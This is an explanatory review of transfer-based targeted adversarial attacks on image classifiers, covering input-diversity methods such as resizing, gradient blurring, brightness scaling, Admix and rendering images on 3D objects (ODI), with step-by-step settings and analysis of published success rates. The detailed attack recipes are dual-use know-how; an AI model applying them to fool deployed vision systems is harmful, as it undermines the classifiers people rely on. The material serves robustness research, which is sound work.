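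The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the gradient stays in place when the image shifts. If a network were indifferent to shifts, its gradient would shift with the image. Undoing the shift would then recover the original gradient every time, and averaging would produce no blur. The supporting experiment found that the average loss on shifted photographs changed smoothly for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't establish the assumption about gradients. It seems safer to think of TI as a smoothing trick that works in some settings than as a faithful average over shifts.

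Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel, a linear kernel whose weights fall off in a straight line, and a Gaussian kernel whose weights follow a bell curve. They built untargeted adversarial images on Inception-v3 with momentum and DI, and tested them on an adversarially trained version of the same network. The success rate was 24.2% without blurring, 32.6% with the uniform kernel, 45.2% with the linear kernel and 46.9% with the Gaussian. Larger kernels helped up to about 15 by 15. Against ordinary victim models they used a 7 by 7 kernel, and targeted attacks usually use 5 by 5, which corresponds to shifts of at most 2 pixels.

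TI is mainly useful against defended models. In a later set of untargeted tests with momentum and the 7 by 7 kernel, it raised the success rate on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 13.1% to 24.8%, but on an ordinary Inception-v4 only from 43.6% to 48.8%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues seeing little benefit from TI alone in targeted attacks on ordinary networks.

### Resizing back to the original size

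DI gives the network a 330-pixel image instead of the usual 299-pixel one. A much larger image would change the network's output too much, which limits how far DI can vary the input. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, removed this limit by shrinking the padded image back to 299 pixels before running the network. Their method, RDI, also drops the probability $p$ and transforms the image at every step.

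Suppose the maximum size is 340 pixels, which Byun and colleagues later used for targeted attacks, and the attacker draws a size of 320. The attacker enlarges the photograph to 320 pixels, pads it to 340 with a border, and shrinks the result to 299, which leaves the photograph about 281 pixels wide. RDI therefore keeps the photograph at its original size or shrinks it by up to 12%, whereas DI can enlarge it by up to 10%. With a maximum of 500, RDI can shrink the photograph to 179 pixels, or 60% of its original width.

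The best maximum size for random resizing depends on whether the attacker also blurs the gradient (TI). In untargeted attacks from Inception-v3, Zou and colleagues found that success with RDI alone fell as the maximum size grew from 320 to 500. When they added TI, success kept rising until the maximum size passed 520, then dropped slightly.

They attribute this to stripes in the gradient. When they plotted the gradient of a resized and padded image, they saw rows and columns of zeros, and more of them at larger sizes. Blurring destroys detail in an ordinary picture but leaves vertical and horizontal stripes much the same, so they conclude that the stripes protect the gradient from some of the damage TI does by blurring it.

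A simpler possibility is that TI repairs damage that RDI does. In a plain sign attack, pixels with zero gradient at a given step don't move, because zero has no sign. TI's blurring fills these gaps with values from neighbouring pixels. This would also explain why large sizes hurt without TI. An attack that filled the gaps without blurring anything else would help to separate the two explanations.

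Against the adversarially trained Inception-v3, replacing DI with RDI raised untargeted success from 46.6% to 59.1%. Both attacks also used TI and momentum. When the attacks used four surrogates together, the gain shrank to 1.2 points, from 83.8% with DI to 85.0% with RDI. Perhaps the extra variety matters less when the surrogates are already varied.

The same paper introduces the diversity ensemble, which runs RDI at five maximum sizes (340, 380, 420, 460 and 500) in every step and takes a weighted average of the five sets of logits:

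$$l(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, l\big(T(x,S_k)\big), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

$S_k$ is the maximum size and $l$ is the list of logits. With the logit loss that targeted attacks now use, averaging the logits is the same as averaging the losses, so this is the expected-loss estimate with five draws. The two differ slightly with cross-entropy, which Zou's team used. Success on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 rose again, from 59.1% to 70.1%, but each step takes five passes through the network instead of one.

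### Darker copies and added photographs

A network's prediction depends little on how bright the picture is. Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 photographs by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the average loss on four networks stayed nearly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. They didn't know why, but suggested that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network, might cancel the change.

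Their scale-invariant method, SI, averages the gradient over five copies of the image:

$$\hat g=\frac15\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_x J\!\left(\frac{x}{2^i},\,t\right)$$

A pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. ("Scale" here refers to pixel values, not image size.) The factors are fixed, so the transformation is not random. The darkest copy has a factor of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is below the lowest brightness in the team's own test. It is unknown whether this copy still preserves the loss, and it may be useful because it does not.

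Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, added other photographs to the input image. They got the idea from mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Using mixup directly in an attack lowered untargeted success on the surrogate, Inception-v3, from 100.0% to 71.8%, and hardly changed success on Inception-v4, which went from 43.6% to 44.2%. The team suspected that the second image contributed too much and that its label pulled the gradient in an irrelevant direction.

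Admix therefore adds only a faint copy of the second image and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x=\gamma_i\,(x+\eta\,x'), \qquad \gamma_i=\frac{1}{2^i},\quad \eta=0.2$$

Here $x'$ is a random photograph from another class. If a pixel is 150 in the main image and the added photograph has 100 at the same position, the blended value is 170 at full brightness, 85 at half brightness, and so on. Each step uses three added photographs at five brightness levels. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes the added photographs and leaves SI.

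In the untargeted tests by Wang and colleagues, all with momentum and with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Gradients per step | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 1 | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| DI | 1 | 64.3% | 19.9% |
| SI | 5 | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 39.0% |

Admix leads clearly, but it uses fifteen times as much computation per step as DI, and every attack ran for 10 steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how DI would have done with fifteen random resizes per step. It also doesn't show how much of Admix's lead over SI comes from the added photographs rather than from averaging three times as many gradients.

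### What resizing does for targeted attacks

All of the papers that introduced these methods for transfer attacks tested them mainly on untargeted attacks, with few steps. The cleanest targeted evidence is in the supplement to the paper by Byun and colleagues, who proposed rendering the image on 3D objects (ODI) and needed baselines. They started from an attack with momentum, TI, the logit loss and 300 steps, then added one transformation at a time. DI used a maximum size of 330 and $p=0.7$. The targeted success rates for six of the pairs are:

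| Surrogate → victim | MI + TI only | with ATTA | with DI | with RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 3.2% | 6.6% | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 8.4% | 14.7% | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 6.5% | 10.6% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 11.2% | 31.5% |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 4.4% |

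These gaps are far too large to be sampling error, at least for the surrogates other than Inception-v3. They also matter for the debate about loss functions, because the logit loss looked very strong in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those attacks included DI. Without any resizing, an attack with the same loss and 300 steps succeeds on only 3.2% of images when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

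RDI beats DI on every row. The gains are largest from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 and from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, where RDI roughly triples the success rate. Unlike DI, RDI transforms the image at every step, allows a slightly larger maximum size, and shrinks the image back to its original size. We can't tell from these runs which of these differences matters. RDI took 2.3 seconds per image on ResNet-50, the same as the attack with no resizing, while DI took 2.7 because the network had to process a larger image.

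For attacks crafted on ResNet-50, adding brightness scaling (SI) to RDI raised the success rate from 67.8% to 71.2% on VGG-16 and from 32.4% to 56.6% on Inception-v3. It also increased the time per image to 11.2 seconds.

Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues combined DI, TI and momentum in an untargeted attack on a defended model, an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and fooled it on 37.4% of images. In later targeted runs by Byun and colleagues, neither DI nor RDI ever succeeded against that type of model from any of the four surrogates. The two experiments used different settings, most obviously the size of the blur, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that untargeted gains carry over to targeted attacks.

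### Why did a learned transformation do so badly?

Resizing is an arbitrary choice, and a transformation designed to break adversarial images might help more. Wu and colleagues based the adversarial transformation-enhanced transfer attack (ATTA) on this idea. They trained a small network to neutralise adversarial images, then built new adversarial images that could withstand it.

In the targeted runs above, ATTA reached 6.6% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, about double the 3.2% without it but less than a ninth of what random resizing achieved. It took 14.1 seconds per image. ATTA's inventors had designed it for untargeted attacks with few steps, so Byun and colleagues trained its transformation network on targeted images with the logit loss to make the comparison fairer.

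They hypothesize that ATTA fails because it uses the same fixed transformation at every step. In terms of the expected loss, $\mathcal{D}$ then contains a single learned transformation, and over 300 steps an attack can overfit to it, just as it overfits to the surrogate. They also note that the transformation network has only two layers, so it can do little more than blur or sharpen the picture. This is a separate explanation, because a richer transformation might work even if it were fixed, and choosing randomly among several blurs might work even though each one is simple.

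Their runs don't distinguish between these explanations, and ATTA may also be poorly suited to targeted attacks. One test that needs little compute would be to run DI with a single size and position, chosen at the start and kept for all 300 steps. If success fell back to a few per cent, randomness would matter more, and if it stayed near 60%, the kind of transformation would.

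## How does rendering the image on 3D objects work?

Object-based diverse input, or ODI, replaces random resizing with a small computer-graphics scene. At each step of the attack, the attacker maps the current adversarial image onto a virtual object such as a pillow, renders the object from a random viewpoint under random lighting, and runs the surrogate model on the resulting picture. The gradient passes back through the scene to the flat image. After the last step, the attacker keeps only the flat image.

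Byun and colleagues took the idea from printed promotional merchandise. A mug bends the picture on it, the lighting changes its colours, and part of it may be out of sight, but people still recognise a clear print. The team reasoned that if an adversarial image really looks like an airplane to the surrogate, the surrogate should still detect an airplane when the image is on a mug. A pattern that relies on a quirk of the surrogate would be less likely to work after these changes.

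The analogy is imperfect because a person can see both a pillow and the airplane on it, while the classifier has to output one label. ImageNet has a class for pillows, so "pillow" would also be a correct answer. This is less of a problem with the logit loss, which Byun's team used throughout, than with cross-entropy, because the logit loss rewards a higher airplane score but not a lower pillow score.

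### Meshes, textures and light

*Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) describes a renderer as a function that takes the shapes in a scene, their materials, the camera and the lights, and outputs an image.

ODI's 3D objects are meshes, which are sets of points in space, called vertices, joined here by flat triangles. The colours come from a texture map, a flat picture wrapped around the mesh like the label on a tin. Every vertex has a matching position on the texture map, so the renderer can work out which part of the map covers any point on a triangle.

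To colour a pixel, the renderer first finds the nearest triangle that covers it from the camera's position. It then writes the pixel's position as a weighted average of the triangle's corners and uses the same weights to find a point on the texture map. If the corners correspond to the points (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100) on the map, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pixel takes its colour from the point (30, 20). The point rarely lands exactly on one texture pixel, so the renderer usually mixes the colours of the nearest few.

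Lighting comes next. ODI uses PyTorch3D, an open-source graphics library, whose shading code calculates

$$\text{colour} = (\text{ambient} + \text{diffuse}) \times \text{texture} + \text{specular}$$

Ambient light has the same strength everywhere. PyTorch3D's *lighting* documentation explains that diffuse light follows Lambert's cosine law, which makes its strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light's direction and a line perpendicular to the surface. A surface that faces the light directly gets diffuse light at full strength, and one turned 60° away gets half. Specular light is the shine on a glossy surface, and it also depends on the camera's position.

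The same printed colour comes out differently on different parts of a pillow because the diffuse brightness depends on the surface's angle to the light. For example, with a texture value of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ambient brightness of 0.75 and a diffuse brightness of 0.3, the colour where the surface faces the light is (0.75 + 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.63, plus any shine. Where the surface turns 60° away, the diffuse part drops to 0.15 and the colour to 0.54.

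### What makes a renderer differentiable?

A renderer turns a scene into an image. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) defines a differentiable renderer as one that can also pass gradients from the image back to the scene. If brightening a pixel would lower a classifier's loss, for example, the renderer can calculate which changes to the scene would brighten that pixel.

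Choosing the nearest triangle at each pixel makes it hard to get useful gradients from rendering. Kato and colleagues illustrate this with a white triangle beside two black ones. A pixel inside the white triangle stays white when one of the corners moves slightly, so the gradient of its colour with respect to the corner's position is zero. If the corner moves far enough, the pixel suddenly turns black, a change the zero gradient doesn't reflect. PyTorch3D softens these jumps by blending the several nearest triangles at each pixel and fading each triangle's influence towards its edge.

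ODI barely needs this softening, because the attacker never adjusts the shape. Within one step the object, camera and lights are fixed, and the attacker needs only the gradient for the surface colours. Athalye and colleagues had already noted, in their work on adversarial 3D objects, that every rendered pixel is then a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Rendering therefore has the same form, $Mx + b$, as resizing and padding. In ODI, $M$ moves, mixes and dims the pixels of the adversarial image, while $b$ contains everything that doesn't depend on them: the bare parts of the object, the shine and the background. Athalye's team modified an existing renderer to output the texture position that each screen pixel came from, built $M$ and $b$ from those positions, and differentiated the formula rather than the renderer.

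Bending a picture around a pillow is a linear transformation of its pixel values, even though the pillow's surface is curved. The curvature only affects where each pixel value goes, so doubling every value in the picture would double its contribution to the render.

Backpropagation therefore follows the same rule as for resizing, with the lighting as an extra factor. Light that multiplies a printed colour by 0.8 also multiplies its gradient by 0.8, so brightly lit parts of the image receive larger gradients than dim ones. Image pixels hidden in a view receive no gradient from it, but their values usually still change because momentum carries over gradients from earlier steps.

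### One step of ODI

These are the steps and settings that Byun and colleagues published for their ImageNet experiments, with colours and brightness on a scale where 1 is full strength:

1. Pick one of three objects at random: a snack packet, a pillow or a book. Each comes with a mesh, a texture map and a marked rectangle on that map.
2. Paint the whole texture map in one random colour, with values between 0.1 and 0.7.
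3. Resize the adversarial image to fit the marked rectangle and paste it in.
4. Draw three camera angles, each between −35° and 35°. Elevation moves the camera up or down, azimuth moves it sideways around the object, and tilt rotates the view.
5. Draw a camera distance between 0.8 and 1.2 times the default.
6. Draw an ambient brightness between 0.6 and 0.9 and a diffuse brightness between 0 and 0.5. Shift the light by a random amount, up to 2 units, from its default position 4 units from the centre of the scene.
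7. Render the object.
8. Fill the area around it with random pixel values.
9. Run the surrogate on the result, compute the loss, and pass the gradient back to the flat image.

The first eight steps make up the random transformation $T$. Each iteration of the attack draws one new scene, so its gradient is a single-sample estimate of the average gradient over all possible scenes.

In ODI's default view, the picture takes up about 85% of the frame. If that refers to its width, moving the camera in to 0.8 times the default distance enlarges the picture to about 106% of the frame and cuts off its edges, while moving out to 1.2 times shrinks it to about 71%. RDI, with the maximum size of 340 that Byun's team used, only varies the picture between about 88% and 100%. Part of any advantage that ODI has over RDI could therefore come from its wider range of sizes, which doesn't require a 3D object.

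The lighting is milder. Ambient and diffuse light together multiply the printed colours by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4. Lin and colleagues found that scaling brightness by 0.1 to 1.3 hardly changes a network's average loss, and nearly all of the lighting's range falls within those limits.

### Where ODI enters the attack

ODI only changes how the attacker computes the gradient. The attacker then applies momentum (MI) and blurring (TI), before the usual sign step and clipping:

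$$\hat g = \nabla_{x_i} J(\mathrm{ODI}(x_i), t)$$

$$\tilde g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_1}, \qquad g_{i+1} = W * \tilde g_{i+1}$$

$W$ is the blur kernel, and the decay factor $\mu$ is 1. The budget of 16 applies only to the flat image, so the painted colour, the shading and the noisy background can change the surrogate's input by any amount.

Oddly, the second line of the published algorithm blurs the running total instead of the new gradient, and keeps the blurred total for the next iteration. A gradient from ten iterations ago has therefore been blurred eleven times. Repeated blurring gradually removes the fine detail of old gradients, so the fine detail of the perturbation comes mostly from recent ones. An attacker could instead blur each gradient once before adding it to the total. Byun's team didn't compare the two orders, and it is hard to guess which would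 transfer better.

### What rendering adds to resizing

Random resizing and padding keep the whole photograph visible and upright, scale it uniformly, and leave its brightness unchanged. Rendering it on a 3D object can hide parts of it, rotate it, and change its scale and brightness by different amounts in different places.

Perspective is the simplest case. A flat book cover turned 35° to one side looks about 18% narrower, because the cosine of 35° is 0.82. Its near edge also looks taller than its far edge, by about a third if the cover is half as wide as its distance from the camera. A pattern near one edge therefore reaches the surrogate at a different size from the same pattern near the other edge, whereas resizing would scale both by the same factor.

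The pillow and the packet bend the image more than the book does because their surfaces are more curved. Bending turns straight lines into curves and stretches some parts of the image more than others. Curvature also affects shading. A pillow under a lamp is brighter on one side, so the brightness factor varies from pixel to pixel, whereas SI multiplies the whole image by one number.

Occlusion removes parts of the image. A curved object can hide the part of the image on its far side, and the edge of the frame can cut off more when the camera is close. The attack can't rely on one small patch, because some scenes won't show it. This should spread evidence for the target class across several places, although Byun and colleagues didn't measure where the evidence ended up.

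Rotation tests by Xie and colleagues showed that more variety doesn't always improve results. Each render also discards information, because a tilted or distant print covers fewer pixels than the original image. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that this loss makes ODI hard to use on very small images, such as the 32 by 32 pixel ones in the CIFAR-10 dataset, unless the attacker enlarges them first.

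The attacker could also apply RDI to the image before printing it on the object. Byun's team left this out so that they could compare rendering with resizing without mixing the two. They used only rigid objects, but in their code release, *Object-based Diverse Input (ODI)*, they suggest adding variety with models that can change shape. A T-shirt, for example, could then crease differently in each scene.

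### Earlier attacks kept the object

Byun and colleagues distinguish ODI from earlier attacks that also put a renderer in front of a classifier. Those attacks aimed to produce a 3D object that fools the classifier, while ODI uses 3D objects as a tool to produce a better flat adversarial image. ODI can therefore switch from a pillow to a book between iterations, whereas an attacker who intends to print a turtle has to optimise the same turtle throughout.

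The most similar work is by Athalye's team, who also changed only the colours on the surface. Besides the physical turtle, they made 200 adversarial textures in simulation, using ten 3D models with 20 random target classes each. On average, the classifier gave the target class for 83.4% of random views, a lower rate than for their flat images. They allowed any rotation because a physical object has to fool the classifier from every side. At each step, they averaged the loss over 40 views, at least eight of them new. ODI can use a single view and a narrower range of angles because its views only need to help shape the image.

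Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, gave the attacker control of the scene instead of the picture. They changed the directions in which surfaces face, the lighting and the material, to make a classifier give any wrong label for rendered objects. The classifier was known to the attacker, and on one such network, ResNet-34, the success rates were:

| What the attacker changes | Success rate |
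|---|---|
| Image pixels | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 14.2% |
| Material | 3.4% |
| All three scene properties | 94.9% |

Changing all three scene properties at once nearly matched the pixel attack, but it altered the rendered image about three times as much. According to the team, this is because one physical change affects many pixels together, so the attacker can't adjust them one by one. ODI avoids this restriction because the attacker can still set every pixel of the flat image separately. The lighting and viewpoint vary randomly, and the attack has to work despite those changes.

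*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) moved the vertices themselves, slightly altering the shapes of untextured models of objects such as airplanes and bicycles until a classifier gave a chosen wrong label. This requires gradients for the geometry, so the method has to handle the problem of the nearest triangle. With the camera and lights fixed, the targeted attack succeeded almost every time on both DenseNet and Inception-v3.

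Making one shape work from several directions was much harder. Shapes optimised over five views spread across a 60° range succeeded on 28% of new views from that range. Optimising over 10 views raised the rate to 38%, and 15 views raised it to 48%. This supports the general idea behind input diversification, but the classifier was the same throughout, so the result is weak evidence about whether the shapes would transfer to a different one.

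Xiao and colleagues also rendered their shapes in Mitsuba, a more realistic renderer, keeping the classifier, camera and lights the same. About 60% of the shapes still caused some wrong label, but the targeted attack barely carried over. An attacker who wants a working object must account for such differences between renderers, as well as for real lamps, cameras and printing inks. With ODI, the victim model receives only the flat image, so the scenes don't have to be realistic, and the book can float in front of random coloured noise.

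## How much does 3D rendering add, and which parts of it matter?

In tests by Byun and colleagues, rendering the image on 3D objects instead of randomly resizing it raised the average targeted success rate from 20.3% to 37.6%. Camera movement seems to account for most of the gain, but the evidence comes from a single surrogate model.

The team built adversarial images on ResNet-50, VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, and tested each surrogate's images on nine other networks, seven ordinary classifiers and two adversarially trained ones. Every attack ran for 300 iterations with momentum, TI and the logit loss, as in the team's resizing tests.

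### Taking apart the headline figure

The paper's abstract instead reports a rise from 28.3% to 47.0%. The 47.0% is for ODI combined with variance tuning (VT). At each step, VT also computes gradients at several random images near the current one (five in this paper) and uses the difference between their average and the current gradient to steady the updates. The 28.3% is the average for the best baseline on each surrogate, which was RDI with brightness scaling (SI) for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and RDI with VT for DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3.

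Averaging the published rates over the nine victims gives:

| Surrogate | DI | RDI | RDI + SI | RDI + VT | ODI | ODI + VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.8% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 53.4% | 60.8% |
| VGG-16 | 4.5% | 14.9% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 29.8% | 31.7% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 29.9% |
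| All four | 12.6% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 26.3% | 37.6% | 47.0% |

We can measure what rendering adds by comparing attacks that differ only in the transformation. Replacing RDI with ODI adds 17.3 points without VT and 20.7 points with it. The headline gain of 18.7 points comes from attacks that also differ in other components, but it falls between these two figures, so it is a fair summary of what rendering contributes. VT adds about 6 points to RDI and 9 to ODI.

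The paper's largest claimed improvements, eightfold and tenfold with VGG-16 as the surrogate, are less informative. They compare ODI (37.7%) and ODI with VT (45.7%) to DI (4.5%), the best previously published method. Replacing DI with RDI already triples the success rate. Compared with RDI, rendering multiplies the success rate by about two and a half.

The averages also include the two adversarially trained victims, on which nearly every attack fails. Without them, RDI averages 26.1% and ODI 48.2%.

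### Which pairs of models benefit

ODI beat RDI on all 28 pairs with an ordinary victim, but the margin varied widely. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, switching from RDI to ODI raised success only from 73.4% to 77.0% on ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, and from 82.9% to 86.8% on DenseNet-121. Success rose from 32.4% to 67.4% on Inception-v3 and from 17.4% to 48.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Rendering adds most where resizing transfers badly. We would expect this if rendering prevents the attack from fitting details that the surrogate shares only with closely related models.

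Among the attacks that use less compute, RDI with SI outperformed ODI without VT on victims that resemble the surrogate, reaching 81.7% on ResNet-18 and 88.5% on DenseNet-121.

Of the four surrogates, VGG-16 gained the most percentage points from rendering, 22.8 on average. Its success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 35.9% to 71.1%. Inception-v3 gained the fewest points, 12.9, but had the largest relative gain because it started from 4.0%. It remained a poor surrogate even with rendering. Its success rate on ResNet-50 was only 17.4%, and its best result without VT was 32.1%, on its successor Inception-v4.

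Independent results suggest that Byun and colleagues implemented their DI baselines properly. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) ran the attack with DI, TI and momentum on the same images and with the same four surrogates, but for 400 iterations. From ResNet-50, it reached 62.8% on VGG-16 and 10.9% on Inception-v3, compared with 62.2% and 10.5% for Byun and colleagues.

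### Is the comparison fair at equal cost?

On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the average times per image were:

| Surrogate | RDI | RDI + SI | RDI + VT | ODI | ODI + VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.3 s | 11.2 s | 14.1 s | 6.0 s | 57.2 s |
| VGG-16 | 5.4 s | 26.2 s | 31.8 s | 9.0 s | 71.9 s |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.5 s | 12.1 s | 15.2 s | 6.2 s | 71.7 s |
| Inception-v3 | 1.9 s | 9.2 s | 11.8 s | 5.5 s | 62.6 s |

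Rendering adds about 12 milliseconds per step, which comes to 3.6 or 3.7 seconds per image, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The relative slowdown is therefore smaller on slower surrogates. ODI takes 2.6 times as long as RDI on ResNet-50 but only 1.7 times as long on VGG-16, which is slower.

As with Admix, computing more gradients per step gives a method an unfair advantage. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) points out that averaging over several transformed copies can improve any method of this type, so it gives each method one copy per step. Using equal numbers of copies can change the ranking. When *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) did this for untargeted attacks, DI beat the newer methods SI, VT and Admix.

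In Byun's comparison, the baselines have the advantage of more gradients per step. SI uses five and VT uses six, while ODI uses one. ODI still has a higher average than either baseline on every surrogate and takes about half the time or less.

The comparison with plain RDI is less settled, because an attacker could use the extra 3.7 seconds for more random resizes or more iterations. Byun's team didn't test this, but the appendix to *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* reports a similar experiment with DI. With ResNet-50 as the source model, averaging ten random resizes per step raised targeted success from 62.8% to 66.9% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 11.2% on Inception-v3. More iterations also helped little on Inception-v3, where the attack with one resize per step reached 9.8% after 200 iterations and 10.9% after 400.

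ODI reached 67.4% on Inception-v3 with one render per step, so extra computation is very unlikely to explain its lead over DI. The extra resizes probably helped so little because momentum already averages over hundreds of draws across hundreds of steps. The same test would be worth running with RDI, which is the stronger baseline.

The computing time for ODI with VT is much harder to justify. VT needs six gradients per step, so it makes RDI about six times slower, but it makes ODI eight to twelve times slower. Generating a thousand images on ResNet-50 takes almost 16 hours with VT instead of 1 hour 40 minutes, and the success rate rises by 7.4 points. Some of this overhead may be avoidable, since Byun and colleagues list an efficient batched version of ODI as unfinished work in their code release. The added time matters to a researcher who wants to test many models, but probably not to an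 attacker who needs only one image, which takes about a minute.

### Choosing the objects

Byun's team also tried each of six objects alone, using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The averages over the nine victims are:

| Objects | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ball | 19.0% |
| T-shirt | 21.4% |
| Cup | 28.0% |
| Snack packet | 36.4% |
| Pillow | 38.5% |
| Book | 38.8% |
| All six | 39.7% |
| Packet, pillow and book | 42.6% |

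Rendering on the ball or the T-shirt transfers worse than RDI, which uses no rendering and averages 24.2% from the same surrogate.

Most of the gain from the chosen three objects doesn't require curvature. A book cover is nearly flat and bends the picture very little, yet the book alone adds 14.6 points to RDI, compared with 18.4 for all three objects. Curvature may still help in combination with flat surfaces, because the pillow did better than the book on VGG-16 (64.1% against 50.9%) but worse on Inception-v3 (44.9% against 52.8%).

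The poor results for the ball and the T-shirt may not be due to curvature, because the objects also differ in how large the print appears and how much of it the camera can see. A ball hides the edges of the picture and shrinks the rest, and either effect could hurt its results. To isolate curvature, an experiment would have to bend a single sheet by different amounts while keeping the visible area the same.

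Mixing objects seems to help. The six objects average 30.4% when used separately, while the pool of all six reaches 39.7%. That is slightly more than the best single object, even though half of the pool's renders use the ball, the T-shirt or the cup. The pool of three beats each single object on every ordinary victim. The attack can't adapt to one object's shape if the next step may use a different object.

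The team also varied the number of balls in the scene, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The average was 14.3% with one ball, 25.4% with two, 27.7% with three and 19.1% with four. One ball is no better than RDI (14.9%), but three nearly double RDI's average. Several balls may help because they can show the picture at several places in one input, though a fourth leaves less room for each print. Even three balls fall well short of the packet, pillow and book, which average 37.7% with the same surrogate.

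### Moving the camera

For the remaining tests, Byun and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the pillow as the only object. They changed one setting at a time from the defaults (angles up to 35°, distances from 0.8 to 1.2, random-pixel background). The averages over the nine victims are:

| Setting changed | Value | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | | 16.5% |
| Camera angles | up to 5° | 4.6% |
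| | up to 15° | 10.2% |
| | up to 25° | 14.6% |
| | up to 45° | 15.4% |
| Camera distance | fixed | 12.2% |
| | 0.9 to 1.1 | 13.9% |
| Background | black | 15.1% |
| | random solid colour | 15.5% |
| | blurred copy of the image | 15.6% |

When the camera turns by at most 5°, ODI averages 4.6%, barely better than RDI's 4.0%, even though it keeps the pillow's curved surface, the random lighting, the random colour around the picture and the full range of distances. Letting the camera turn by up to 35° raises the average to 16.5%. On this surrogate, nearly all of ODI's advantage over RDI depends on the changing viewpoint.

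ODI's wider range of sizes doesn't by itself explain its lead over RDI, because varying the size achieves almost nothing when the camera hardly turns. It does help once the camera can turn, since fixing the camera's distance lowers the average success rate from 16.5% to 12.2%. The tests didn't reach the point at which a wider range of distances stops helping, because the widest range tried was 0.8 to 1.2.

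They attribute the drop at 45° to overfitting to the drastic transformation. But the drop is small and comes mainly from Inception-v4 (30.5% to 26.0%) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (24.9% to 22.2%). The rates hardly change on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v2. Loss of detail could also explain the drop, since a flat picture turned 45° sideways keeps only 71% of its width, compared with 82% at 35°. Success seems to level off around 35° rather than peak sharply there.

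Viewpoint still combines several effects, because tilt, azimuth and elevation always varied together. Tilt only rotates the picture within the frame, which doesn't require a 3D model. Azimuth and elevation add foreshortening, and on a pillow they also determine which parts of the print are visible. Varying tilt alone, and then azimuth and elevation without tilt, would separate the effect of rotation from that of a change in perspective.

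An experiment without 3D objects suggests that perspective itself helps. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared ways of distorting a flat image in untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 to ConViT, a transformer-based classifier. The attack succeeded 13.7% of the time without any transformation, 41.3% with affine transformations, which can shift, scale, rotate and slant the image, and 49.3% with perspective transformations. Two kinds of flexible warping did less well than either, at 37.5% and 23.0%. This matches the strong result for the book, but the experiment covers only one pair of models, and untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones, so it doesn't show how much of ODI's targeted gain a flat transformation would reproduce.

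### Light, colour and background

The choice of background makes little difference. The four options are within 1.4 points of each other, and even plain black keeps most of the gain.

Byun's team never switched off the random lighting, the shine or the random colour painted around the picture, so these tests don't show whether they matter. The result at 5° shows only that they aren't enough by themselves.

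*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) provides indirect evidence from a system that learns which of 20 transformations to apply to each image. Based on how often the system chose each one, the paper concludes that geometric changes help transfer more than colour changes, and that rescaling helps most. However, how often the system picks a transformation is only a rough measure of its value, and brightness changes clearly can help targeted attacks. Adding SI, which varies brightness, to RDI raised the average over the four surrogates from 20.3% to 27.5%. Rerunning ODI with constant white light would settle whether its varied lighting matters, and would add only one row to the table.

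The ablations compare objects on DenseNet-121, numbers of balls on VGG-16, and cameras and backgrounds on Inception-v3. Because the surrogate models differ, we can't add the effects together. The camera results also come from the surrogate with the lowest success rates. On ResNet-50, where RDI already averages 38.1%, the viewpoint might account for a smaller share of the gain.

### Did the team tune on the test?

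The packet, the pillow and the book have the three best individual averages on the nine victim models, and the final scores come from the same nine models. The three-object pool's figures in the object comparison are identical to ODI's DenseNet-121 results in the main table. The default angles, distances and background are also the best of the values tested. A real attacker gets no feedback from the victim and would have to compare settings on other models.

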